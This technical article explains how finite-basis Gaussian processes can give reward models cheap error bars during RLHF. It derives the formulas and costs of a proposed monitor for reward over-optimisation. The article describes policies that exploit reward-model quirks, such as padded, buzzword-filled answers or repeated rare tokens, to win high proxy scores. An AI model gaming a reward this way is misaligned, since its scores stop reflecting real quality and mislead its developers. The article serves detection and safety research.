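# Reduced-rank Gaussian processes for cheap reward-model uncertainty during training

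## Reward-model uncertainty and the cost of an exact Gaussian process

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses, with higher scores for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model (the "policy") to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

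An ordinary reward model returns only a score, with no indication of how reliable that score is, even when a response is unlike anything in the comparison data. A Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method, gives each prediction an error bar that widens as the input moves away from the training data. Computing it exactly takes a great deal of computation on large datasets. Reduced-rank approximations replace the exact process with a weighted sum of a limited number of fixed functions, which reduces the computation enough to produce an error bar for every response during training. It is still unclear whether the approximate error bar also widens for inputs far from the training data.

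### Scores learned from comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y', it puts the probability that an annotator prefers y at

σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

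Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Add any amount s(x) that depends on the prompt alone and every predicted probability stays where it was, so two reward models can disagree about the score of every single response and still fit the data equally well. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, treat this as a reason not to put error bars on single scores at all, since part of the spread is an arbitrary offset that no amount of data removes. They model the difference between two responses directly. A milder remedy is to fix the offset by convention. In *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, the groups of parallel reward models carry an extra training term that pulls their scores toward zero, because free offsets would otherwise inflate the spread between them. Either way, the quantity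 with a clear meaning is the variance of a difference:

Var[r(x,y) − r(x,y')] = Var[r(x,y)] + Var[r(x,y')] − 2 Cov[r(x,y), r(x,y')].

Any shared offset cancels here. Someone who reads off the first term alone may be looking at nothing but the offset.

### Over-optimisation

A policy optimized hard enough against a learned score tends to produce responses that score well but are not good. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because of some quirk in the reward model. This differs slightly from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. Here the score keeps improving, but it measures quality imperfectly.

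Measuring the effect with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its scores, the "gold" rewards, to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised against a proxy, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, a pattern called over-optimisation.

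They optimised in two ways. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy alone: it draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-N they computed as log N − (N − 1)/N. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that the gold reward followed

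- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

with constants a and b fitted separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-N formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and only then ran the experiment out to N = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and so a later and higher peak.

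Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mostly to the policy moving out of the region where the proxy had training data, which weakens the link between proxy and gold. If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy would select partly for noise, and the gold reward would lag behind but never fall. Their explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure it. It matters here because, if it is correct, the harmful responses lie far from the data, where a Gaussian process should report high variance.

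Later work broadly agrees with this picture. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons n from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly like √(log n). Plain log n fits almost as well for their smallest proxy (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Collecting more comparisons therefore reduces the problem only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log n) by about 40%.

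The standard brake is a KL penalty. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the policy at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate the known solution: the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and rescales. The offset s(x) drops out in the rescaling, so it does no harm at this stage. Errors do not drop out. At β = 0.1, a response whose score is too high by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight it should have.

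It is unclear how much the penalty helps. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty, although they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence.

Trainers already log the divergence, so everyone can also use it as a monitor. But it doesn't distinguish between kinds of movement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift far in directions unrelated to reward, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. An error bar on the reward is worth computing only if it adds information that the divergence doesn't provide.

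### Lack of data and annotator noise

Two annotators may read the same pair of poems and prefer different ones. Asking more annotators would measure this disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it. This is annotator noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few comparisons near a response, and it shrinks as more are collected. A predicted preference of 50% can come from either kind of uncertainty.

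Epistemic uncertainty is the part that matters for a training monitor. Label noise also does some damage, but it seems milder. When Aouad and colleagues sampled their labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of the labels changed, but the best reachable gold reward still grew in the same slow way, with a slightly looser fit. Some reward models predict a variance alongside each response's score, but that variance usually represents disagreement among people and is hard to estimate from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two coarse "anchor" labels for this reason. Such a variance could accurately reflect human disagreement and still be small on a bizarre response that no annotator has seen.

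### The exact Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. In its formulas x stands for the whole input, which here means a vector that represents a prompt and its response together. The user chooses a kernel k(x,x'), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before any data come in. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

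k(x,x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2ℓ²)),

whose length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values stop having much to do with each other.

Now take n training inputs with observed values t, each with Gaussian noise of variance τ². Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, and k* the list of kernel values between them and a new input x*. Solin and Särkkä (2014), in *Hilbert Space Methods for Reduced-Rank Gaussian Process Regression*, give the exact answer before they approximate it:

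- posterior mean = k*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ t
- posterior variance = k(x*,x*) − k*ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k*

The variance starts from its prior value and loses whatever the nearby data account for. With prior variance 1, noise variance 0.1 and a single observation, it reduces to 1 − k²/1.1, where k is the kernel value between the new input and the observed one. If the observed value was 2, the predictions are:

| Distance from the observation | Kernel value | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
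|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 1 length-scale | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 length-scales | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 3 length-scales | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The observation has almost no effect three length-scales away, where the prediction is back at the prior mean of zero and the error bar is back at full width.

For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie, not on the observed values t. So if every annotator wrongly prefers long answers, the error bar on long answers will still be narrow, and it will give no warning when a policy's answers grow longer within the range of the data.

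Comparisons are either-or answers rather than noisy measurements, so the formulas need adapting. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) did this for robots in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, where people compared pairs of robot movements in a variant of mini-golf. They used a Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable reward values and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at that point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison with predicted probability p adds curvature p(1 − p), so a prediction of 50% adds 0.25 and a prediction of 99% adds about 0.01. The labels therefore affect the variance, but only through these weights. To remove the free constant, Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to zero at one arbitrary point, which is enough for a single robot task, but a language-model reward would need one such point for every prompt.

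A direct implementation of an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to n³ to invert the kernel matrix and memory proportional to n² to store it. The largest training set in *RewardUQ* has about 273,000 comparisons. With one row per comparison and 8 bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 600 GB. Bıyık and colleagues use a row for each of the two items in a comparison, which makes the matrix four times as large, about 2.4 TB.

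Memory limits an exact Gaussian process more than computation does. Fitting takes on the order of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, repeated several times because the Laplace approximation has to search for its peak. Each new response then takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, fewer than running a reward model with several billion parameters over a few hundred tokens takes. But the matrix takes up 600 GB, which would nearly fill eight 80 GB accelerators that the training run needs for other things. And 273,000 pairs is no longer a large dataset. The Skywork reward models that *RewardUQ* takes as one of its starting points were trained on around 26 million pairs, for which the matrix would take up more than 5 million GB.

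### What a training monitor needs

A monitor has to put an error bar on every response the policy samples, so the error bar must require little compute compared with the score itself. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rules out running several full reward models side by side.

The error bar also has to be calibrated on what the policy is writing now, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies on those responses. Pan and colleagues adjust their reward intervals on held-out data and prove that the intervals then cover the true reward as often as promised, provided that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. But they want intervals because the policy drifts away from that distribution during training, and the guarantee weakens as it drifts.

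A rare, extreme score can also reverse what a model learns. Pan and colleagues describe a group of four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. Their training method, GRPO, compares each score with the group's average, which the padded answer raises to 9. The good answer therefore gets a small penalty (−0.15) and the padded one a large reward (+1.66). A monitor that averages its error bars over a big batch could easily miss such a case. If one response in a thousand has variance 1 and the rest have 0.09, the average is only 0.091.

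The evidence on whether low-compute Gaussian processes can meet these demands is indirect. Mathematical bounds limit the gap between an approximation and the exact process, but they don't establish whether the exact process describes rewards well. Tests on held-out comparisons measure calibration without involving a policy. *RewardUQ* deliberately excludes reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the error bars separate from the effects of training.

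Xu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They put an approximate Gaussian process on top of an 8-billion-parameter preference model and used it during reinforcement learning to send uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge. On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, sending the most uncertain 9% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 87.5%. The error bar therefore does find comparisons that the model gets wrong. But Xu and colleagues scored their finished policies on benchmarks and did not track a gold reward through training, so their results do not show whether the error bar would have widened before the gold reward began to fall.

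No published study appears to have run the direct experiment, which would be to fit a reduced-rank Gaussian process to a language-model reward model and train a policy against it until the gold reward has peaked and fallen. The variance on the policy's own responses could then be checked to see whether it predicted the fall.

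## How a finite basis gives an error bar, and what it costs per response

An exact Gaussian process needs at least one matrix row per comparison, but a finite-basis approximation needs only one per basis function. The developer picks the number of basis functions, m, and the matrix stays the same size as comparisons are added.

### From random weights to an error bar

Take m fixed functions φ₁, …, φ_m and write the unknown function as a weighted sum of them:

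f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

Only the weights are unknown. Before any data arrive, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and its own variance. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of those variances, and let φ(x) be the column of m function values at x, which are the "features" of x. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. That makes f a Gaussian process, with kernel

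k(x,x') = φ(x)ᵀ Λ φ(x').

Now suppose there are n noisy measurements of f, with noise variance τ². Let Φ be the n × m matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs. Gaussian evidence adds up in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. The prior contributes a precision of Λ⁻¹ and the measurements contribute ΦᵀΦ/τ², so the weights end up with covariance (Λ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/τ²)⁻¹. The function's value at a new input is φ(x)ᵀw, and its variance is therefore

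Var[f(x)] = φ(x)ᵀ (Λ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/τ²)⁻¹ φ(x) = τ² φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + τ²Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ φ(x).

Solin and Särkkä derive the same expression by applying a standard matrix identity to the exact formula. This step introduces no error, so if the developer's intended kernel were φ(x)ᵀΛφ(x'), the error bar would be exact. All the error comes from using this kernel in place of the intended one, and the known error bounds apply to that substitution.

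Suppose there are two basis functions, both weights have prior variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. After a single measurement at an input with features (1, 0), the variance at that input drops from 1 to 0.1/1.1 = 0.09. The variance at an input with features (0, 1) stays at 1, because the measurement gives no information about the second weight. At an input with features (0.6, 0.8), the variance is 0.36 × 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.67. The exact formula gives the same number, since the kernel value between this input and the measured one is 0.6, and 1 − 0.6²/1.1 = 0.67.

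A thousand more measurements at (1, 0) would not change the variance at (0, 1). But once the measurements cover both directions, the variance is low at every input with features of ordinary size, however unusual the input is. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calls this problem variance starvation, which is its established name.

### Learning from comparisons

Annotators supply choices rather than measurements. Write φ(x,y) for the features of prompt x together with response y. For comparison number i, let

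u_i = φ(x_i, y_i⁺) − φ(x_i, y_i⁻)

be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The reward difference is then wᵀu_i, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(wᵀu_i). Up to a constant, the negative log of the posterior is

−Σ log σ(wᵀu_i) + ½ wᵀΛ⁻¹w.

This function is convex, so a numerical optimiser can find its only minimum, ŵ. The posterior is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the Laplace approximation comes in again, this time for the weights. The curvature at ŵ, which is the second derivative of the expression above, is

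H = Λ⁻¹ + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) u_i u_iᵀ, with p_i = σ(ŵᵀu_i).

The weights have approximate covariance H⁻¹. For two responses whose features differ by v, the reward difference has variance vᵀH⁻¹v.

Here p(1 − p) replaces the 1/τ² in the regression formula. A comparison therefore counts as a measurement of the reward difference with noise variance 4 when the model's predicted probability p is 50%, and about 100 when p is 99%. Such comparisons are much weaker evidence than the measurement in the example above. Reducing the variance of one reward difference from 1 to 0.1 takes 36 comparisons along the same direction, even if p is 50% for all of them.

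Some researchers drop the weights because the p_i depend on ŵ, so the whole sum has to be recomputed whenever new comparisons change ŵ. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in setting every weight to 1, which makes H a running total. But a weight of 1 is at least four times too large, so where the comparisons outweigh the prior, the variance comes out at least four times too small. For comparisons rated at 99%, the factor is about 100. *RewardUQ* also multiplies the standard deviation by a scaling factor, but this can correct only a uniform error, not one that varies from 4 to 100 between regions.

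The derivation doesn't require a linear reward head, so a developer could in principle apply the Laplace approximation to the whole reward model. But H has a row and a column for every uncertain weight, so for 7 billion weights it would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 2 × 10²⁰ bytes. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) add in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that the curvature matrix of a full network may be indefinite, in which case its inverse isn't a covariance. They compute the matrix only for the final layer, a reward head with about 512 weights on a frozen language model, so H has about 262,000 entries.

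### Why the error bar belongs on a difference

The Bradley-Terry model leaves a free offset in the reward for each prompt, and the finite-basis formulas show exactly where that offset ends up.

Suppose the first feature depends only on the prompt and equals 3 for two responses to it. The second feature is 1 for one response and 0 for the other, and each weight has prior variance 1. Every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the first entry of u_i is always zero and no amount of data changes the first weight's variance. Suppose the comparisons reduce the second weight's variance to 0.01. The two rewards then have variances of 9.01 and 9.00, but their difference has a variance of only 0.01. Nearly all of the uncertainty in each reward comes from an offset that both responses share, which has no effect on which response is better.

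A real embedding spreads the prompt over several coordinates, but whatever part of it the responses share cancels in the same way. How the error bars are combined also matters. *RewardUQ* computes a standard deviation for each response separately, then bounds a preference probability using the upper end of one reward's interval and the lower end of the other's. In the example, this adds two standard deviations of 3.0, although the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the bounds are safe but 60 times too wide. *RewardUQ* has the full matrix H, and using vᵀH⁻¹v would give narrower bounds with the same amount of computation.

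GRPO already supplies a natural difference, the advantage, which is a response's reward relative to its group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works out the error bar for this case. If h_j is the last-layer embedding of response j and h̄ is the group's mean embedding, the advantage is wᵀ(h_j − h̄) and its standard deviation is

s_j = √((h_j − h̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (h_j − h̄)).

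This also gives the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, in which case training encourages a response it should discourage. An advantage of 1 has a 2% chance of having the wrong sign if its standard deviation is 0.5, and a 31% chance if its standard deviation is 2.

That paper's main method instead measures how far the head's weights would have to move, in the worst direction, before the advantage changed sign. That distance is the advantage divided by the length of h_j − h̄. It doesn't involve H, so a direction covered by thousands of comparisons counts the same as one covered by none. The Bayesian version looks like the better choice for a monitor that should react to distance from the data.

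Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, fix the offset by convention, requiring the reward to average zero over all prompts and over the previous policy's responses. This is enough for their training objective, because offsets change that objective only by their average, but the convention still allows an offset of +5 on one prompt and −5 on another. Subtracting the group mean gives each prompt its own reference.

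### Four ways to choose the basis

The formulas hold for any set of functions, but how the error bar behaves away from the data depends on which set the developer picks. There are four main options.

Solin and Särkkä use sine waves on a box. In one dimension the box runs from −L to L, and the functions are

φ_j(x) = L^(−1/2) sin(πj(x + L)/(2L)).

These are eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator, which in one dimension is just the second derivative: differentiating the sine twice returns the same sine times a constant. Each wave has a frequency ω_j = πj/(2L). The prior variance of its weight is S(ω_j), where S is the kernel's spectral density, the Fourier transform that describes how the kernel spreads its variance over frequencies. For the squared-exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ,

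S(ω) = √(2π) ℓ exp(−ℓ²ω²/2).

The weights on high-frequency waves have very small prior variances, so the sum can stop early. With L = 1.5 and ℓ = 0.3, the prior variance is 0.72 for the first weight, 0.22 for the fifth and 0.005 for the tenth. *Practical Hilbert space approximate Bayesian Gaussian processes for probabilistic programming* (Riutort-Mayol, Bürkner and colleagues, 2023) gives a fitted rule of thumb that about 1.75 L/ℓ waves suffice for this kernel, as long as the box extends far enough past the data. Here, that is nine waves.

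A multidimensional basis function is a product of one wave per dimension, so the total number of functions is the product of the number of waves in each dimension. Nine waves per dimension make 81 functions in two dimensions, 6,561 in four and 3.5 billion in ten. A limit of 4,096 functions allows eight waves per dimension in four dimensions, or two per dimension in twelve. The embedding of a 7-billion-parameter model typically has about 4,096 dimensions, and two waves in each would require about 10¹²³³ functions. To use a Laplacian basis for a reward model, the embedding must therefore first be reduced to a handful of numbers, and any information lost in that step can no longer affect the error bar. The waves also fall to zero at the walls of the box, so the variance does too.

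The sines don't depend on the kernel's settings, so with Gaussian noise a developer can compute ΦᵀΦ once and then try many length-scales with little extra computation. With comparisons, the developer can still reuse Φ but must recompute the weighted product, because the weights p_i(1 − p_i) change with every fit.

Random Fourier features avoid the explosion in dimensions by drawing frequencies at random instead of laying them out on a grid. For the squared-exponential kernel, each frequency ω_i is a vector drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/ℓ² in every dimension, which is the spectral density rescaled to a probability distribution. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes out the resulting function. With D frequencies, unit prior variance and mean zero, it is

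f(x) = D^(−1/2) Σ [a_i cos(ω_iᵀx) + b_i sin(ω_iᵀx)],

where all the weights a_i and b_i have variance 1. That makes m = 2D basis functions. The kernel between two inputs is the average of cos(ω_iᵀ(x − x')) over the frequencies, and this average approaches the true kernel as D grows. At x = x' every cosine is 1, so the prior variance is right everywhere. For two inputs far apart, where the true kernel is close to zero, the average is off by about 1/√(2D), or 0.016 with 2,048 frequencies.

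Some researchers instead give each frequency a single cosine with a random phase, as in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Paired cosines and sines have uniformly lower variance for this kernel, according to *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025).

The third option uses the data themselves. In the Nyström family of methods, the developer picks m inputs, called inducing points. Let K_u be the matrix of kernel values among them and k_u(x) the list of kernel values between them and x. The features are K_u^(−1/2) k_u(x), with weights of variance 1, so the approximate kernel is

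k_u(x)ᵀ K_u⁻¹ k_u(x').

This approximation matches the true kernel at the inducing points. Far from all of them, k_u(x) goes to zero and so does the prior variance, but a monitor needs the variance to be high there. Solin and Särkkä describe a variant, FIC, that restores the correct variance on the diagonal.

The fourth basis is the one reward models already contain. The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding z(x,y), and a linear head turns the embedding into a reward θᵀz(x,y). Give the head's weights a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ each, and the prior covariance between two rewards is

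Cov[θᵀz, θᵀz'] = zᵀz'/λ.

This is a linear kernel, the inner product of the two embeddings up to a constant. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* is therefore a Gaussian process whose basis functions are the embedding's coordinates. It involves no truncation, so for fixed embeddings, the exact method with a linear kernel would give identical error bars on the same comparisons with the same Laplace approximation.

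Unlike a squared-exponential kernel, a linear kernel has no length-scale and doesn't decay with the distance between embeddings. Doubling an embedding doubles the standard deviation. The error bar is also wider when the embedding points in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered. An unusual response with an ordinary embedding still gets a narrow error bar. The formula also treats the embedding as given, although the network learned it from the same comparisons or similar ones.

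*Deep Epistemic Value Functions* points out that random Fourier features amount to a network with one hidden layer of random weights, so the second and fourth options differ mainly in whether the hidden layers were trained. The two also combine well in spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). These apply random Fourier features to a trained network's last hidden layer and use a Laplace approximation for the weights. The error bar then depends on distance from the training data in the hidden space, as it would with a squared-exponential kernel. That distance is meaningful only if the network keeps different inputs apart, so *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) pairs the new output layer with hidden layers that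 preserve distances. A developer who adds random features to a finished reward model gets the new output layer but not the distance-preserving hidden layers.

### The monitor step by step

A monitor built from these parts would work as follows. The first three steps happen once, before reinforcement learning starts.

1. Run the reward model over both responses in every comparison, compute their features and store the differences u_i.
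2. Find ŵ by minimising the penalised loss.
3. Build H and invert it. Call the result P.
4. During training, sample a group of responses to each prompt. The reward model scores them anyway, and the same forward pass produces their embeddings.
5. For each response, subtract the group's mean features to get v_j, and compute s_j² = v_jᵀPv_j.
6. Record the upper tail of s_j as well as its average, and compare both with their values for the starting policy's responses.
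7. When annotators label a new comparison with feature difference u, compute p = σ(ŵᵀu) and q = p(1 − p), then update

P ← P − q (Pu)(Pu)ᵀ / (1 + q uᵀPu).

The last step is a rank-one update, which gives the same P as adding q·uuᵀ to H but avoids inverting H again. If P starts as the identity matrix and u has length 1, a comparison rated at 50% lowers the variance along u from 1 to 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8, and a second identical comparison lowers it to 0.67. The new P can also be used to update the reward weights, ŵ ← ŵ + (1 − p)Pu.

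The update leaves the older comparisons with the weights they had at the last fit. These weights become inaccurate as ŵ changes, and rounding errors build up in P, so a developer should redo steps 2 and 3 from time to time. Step 7 should use only labelled comparisons. Even a million unjudged responses of a new kind provide no evidence about the reward, so they should not change P.

### What each response costs

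For a reward model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens, a forward pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. With m = 4,096 basis functions, computing vᵀPv takes about 2m² = 3.4 × 10⁷ operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the forward pass. A rank-one update of P takes about twice as many operations as computing vᵀPv. At four bytes per entry, P occupies 67 MB.

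The last-layer basis needs no further computation, since the forward pass has already produced the features. Random Fourier features on a 4,096-dimensional embedding add 1.7 × 10⁷ operations for the 2,048 frequencies, which is still negligible.

Memory limits the size of the basis, though. At m = 10⁶, a query takes 2 × 10¹² operations, or 14% of a forward pass, which a developer might accept. But P occupies 4 TB, the full memory of fifty 80 GB accelerators.

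The table compares these figures with the alternatives for 62,000 comparisons, the approximate size of the UltraFeedback dataset that *RewardUQ* used for tuning. The operation counts exclude the one forward pass that every method needs. The refit column covers a single pass over the data, with embeddings already stored for every method except the full ensemble.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra operations per response | Operations per refit |
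|---|---|---|---|
| Finite basis, m = 4,096 | 67 MB | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Finite basis, m = 10⁶ | 4 TB | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| Exact Gaussian process | 15 GB | 8 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Five full reward models | 56 GB | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Ten small heads on one model | 45 MB | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10¹² |

A finite basis saves almost no computation per response compared with an exact Gaussian process. Even with perhaps 2 × 10⁹ operations added for the kernel values, a query to the exact process takes less than a thousandth of the computation of a forward pass, and a refit takes no more than scoring about 17 responses.

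The finite basis does save memory, needing 67 MB instead of 15 GB, and the gap widens with more data. Refitting also takes less compute, because the number of steps grows in proportion to n instead of n³. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features* describes the improvement as a reduction from order n³ to order D³, where D is the number of features. That covers inverting the matrix but not building it, which takes order nD² steps. With n = 62,000 comparisons and D = 4,096 features, building the matrix takes about 15 times as many steps as inverting it.

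Cercola and colleagues compared a Gaussian process with a Bayesian last layer on a test problem, finding the minimum of a mathematical function from comparisons alone. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network with the Bayesian last layer completed all 4,000. The growth of the kernel matrix doesn't explain this failure. With two items per comparison, the matrix for 650 comparisons takes up about 14 MB, and the machine had 13 GB of main memory. Something else in the implementation must have filled it, so the experiment is weak evidence about the limits of Gaussian processes as such.

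The Bayesian head needs fewer forward passes than an ensemble of K full reward models. Five models need five passes per response, and the four extra ones need 56 GB for their parameters at two bytes each. One lighter kind of ensemble trains a separate small adapter for each member and shares the rest of the network, which saves memory but still takes K passes. *RewardUQ* tested this kind only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of compute limits. Another kind puts K small heads on one shared embedding. Ten heads with 256 hidden units per layer use about as much memory and as many operations as the Bayesian head. A developer could still prefer the Bayesian head because its variance comes from a formula and doesn't depend on how differently ten heads were initialized.

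All of these methods except the full ensemble need stored embeddings, and computing them takes more operations than any other step. Embedding 62,000 comparisons means 124,000 forward passes, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 800,000 times as many as building H. If the reward model stays frozen during reinforcement learning, the developer does this only once. But each time someone retrains the whole reward model, every embedding changes, and the old P becomes meaningless and can't be fixed with the rank-one update. One epoch of training takes roughly three times as much compute as a forward pass over the same data, so re-embedding adds about a third to the compute for a one-epoch retraining, which seems tolerable. For a dataset of 26 million pairs, like the one behind the Skywork reward models, re-embedding takes 7 × 10²⁰ operations, and a developer might prefer to embed a sample. A sample gives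 a wider error bar than the full data would justify, but for a monitor, overstating uncertainty is safer than understating it.

In *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), Sun, Shen and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on stored embeddings of 10,000 samples in 28 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model on the same number of samples took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. They estimate that the 6 million forward passes in a typical best-of-500 evaluation would take over 100 hours on one such GPU, while scoring stored embeddings takes about a minute. The small models matched the fine-tuned model on a harmlessness dataset but did worse on a helpfulness dataset.

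Sun and colleagues suggest taking embeddings from the model that writes the responses, since generation produces them anyway. This would also eliminate the reward model's forward pass. It works if the generator doesn't change, but during reinforcement learning the policy's weights change at every step, which changes the embeddings of all the old comparisons. A monitor that used the policy's embeddings would have to keep re-embedding them. A separate, frozen reward model avoids this because its embeddings stay fixed.

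### A working system that scores prompts online

Hu and colleagues built a system close to such a monitor, PAK-UCB, for a different job. It receives prompts one at a time and picks which of several generative models should answer each one. For each model, it keeps a separate kernel regression that predicts the model's score on the prompt, with an error bar. It picks the model whose predicted score plus a multiple of the error bar is highest, so it sometimes picks a model because the prediction for that model is uncertain. It then observes the actual score and adds it to the data.

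With G models, the exact version takes time of order t³/G² and memory of order t²/G in round t. The version with D random frequencies takes time of order tD² and memory of order tD. With two models and the D = 200 that Hu and colleagues used, the random-frequency version becomes faster after about 400 rounds and is about 150 times faster by round 5,000, ignoring constant factors. The published algorithm draws new frequencies and refits from scratch in every round. Keeping the frequencies fixed and using rank-one updates would reduce the time per round to order D², regardless of t.

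In one experiment, the prompts were coding tasks, represented by 768-dimensional embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 56% of the Python completion tasks and Qwen-Plus solved 14%, but on translation from C++ to Java, Qwen-Plus solved 41% and Gemini 24%. The system learned to send each kind of task to the better model. Hu and colleagues also compared random features with the exact kernel and found that they performed similarly and ran much faster. Results held steady with as few as 25 features. Their proof that random features don't harm the choices is less reassuring, because it requires the number of features to grow at least as fast as t⁴, far more than they used in any experiment.

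So 200 random frequencies are enough to give useful error bars on text embeddings with little compute, at least in this setting. Reward-model monitoring is harder. PAK-UCB receives a true score after every choice, so if an error bar is too narrow and leads to a bad choice, the next score helps correct the prediction. A policy in training receives only the proxy reward, so an error bar that is too narrow stays that way until someone labels new comparisons.

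## What the approximation error bounds guarantee

Mathematicians have proved several guarantees that the finite basis behaves like the exact Gaussian process. Most of them bound the kernel error, which is the largest gap between the kernel that the basis produces and the one the developer intended. For a smooth kernel in one, two or three dimensions, these results guarantee an accurate error bar with a basis of practical size. In ten dimensions, the guarantees require far more functions than a monitor could use, and a reward model's embedding has thousands of dimensions.

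### Kernel error in one dimension

For m sine waves on a box from −L to L, Solin and Särkkä prove that

|k(x,x') − k_m(x,x')| ≤ E/L + (2/π) ∫ S(ω) dω, integrating from ω = πm/(2L) to infinity.

Here k is the intended kernel, k_m is the kernel of the m waves, S is the spectral density and E is a constant. Both inputs must lie in a smaller box, from −L̃ to L̃, which contains all the data.

The first term comes from the boundaries at −L and L, where every sine wave is zero but the intended process is not. This mismatch matters less as the boundaries move away from the data. The second term comes from stopping the sum at m waves, which leaves out the part of the kernel's spectrum above the highest wave's frequency, πm/(2L). With a prior variance of 1, the second term equals twice the share of that variance above this frequency.

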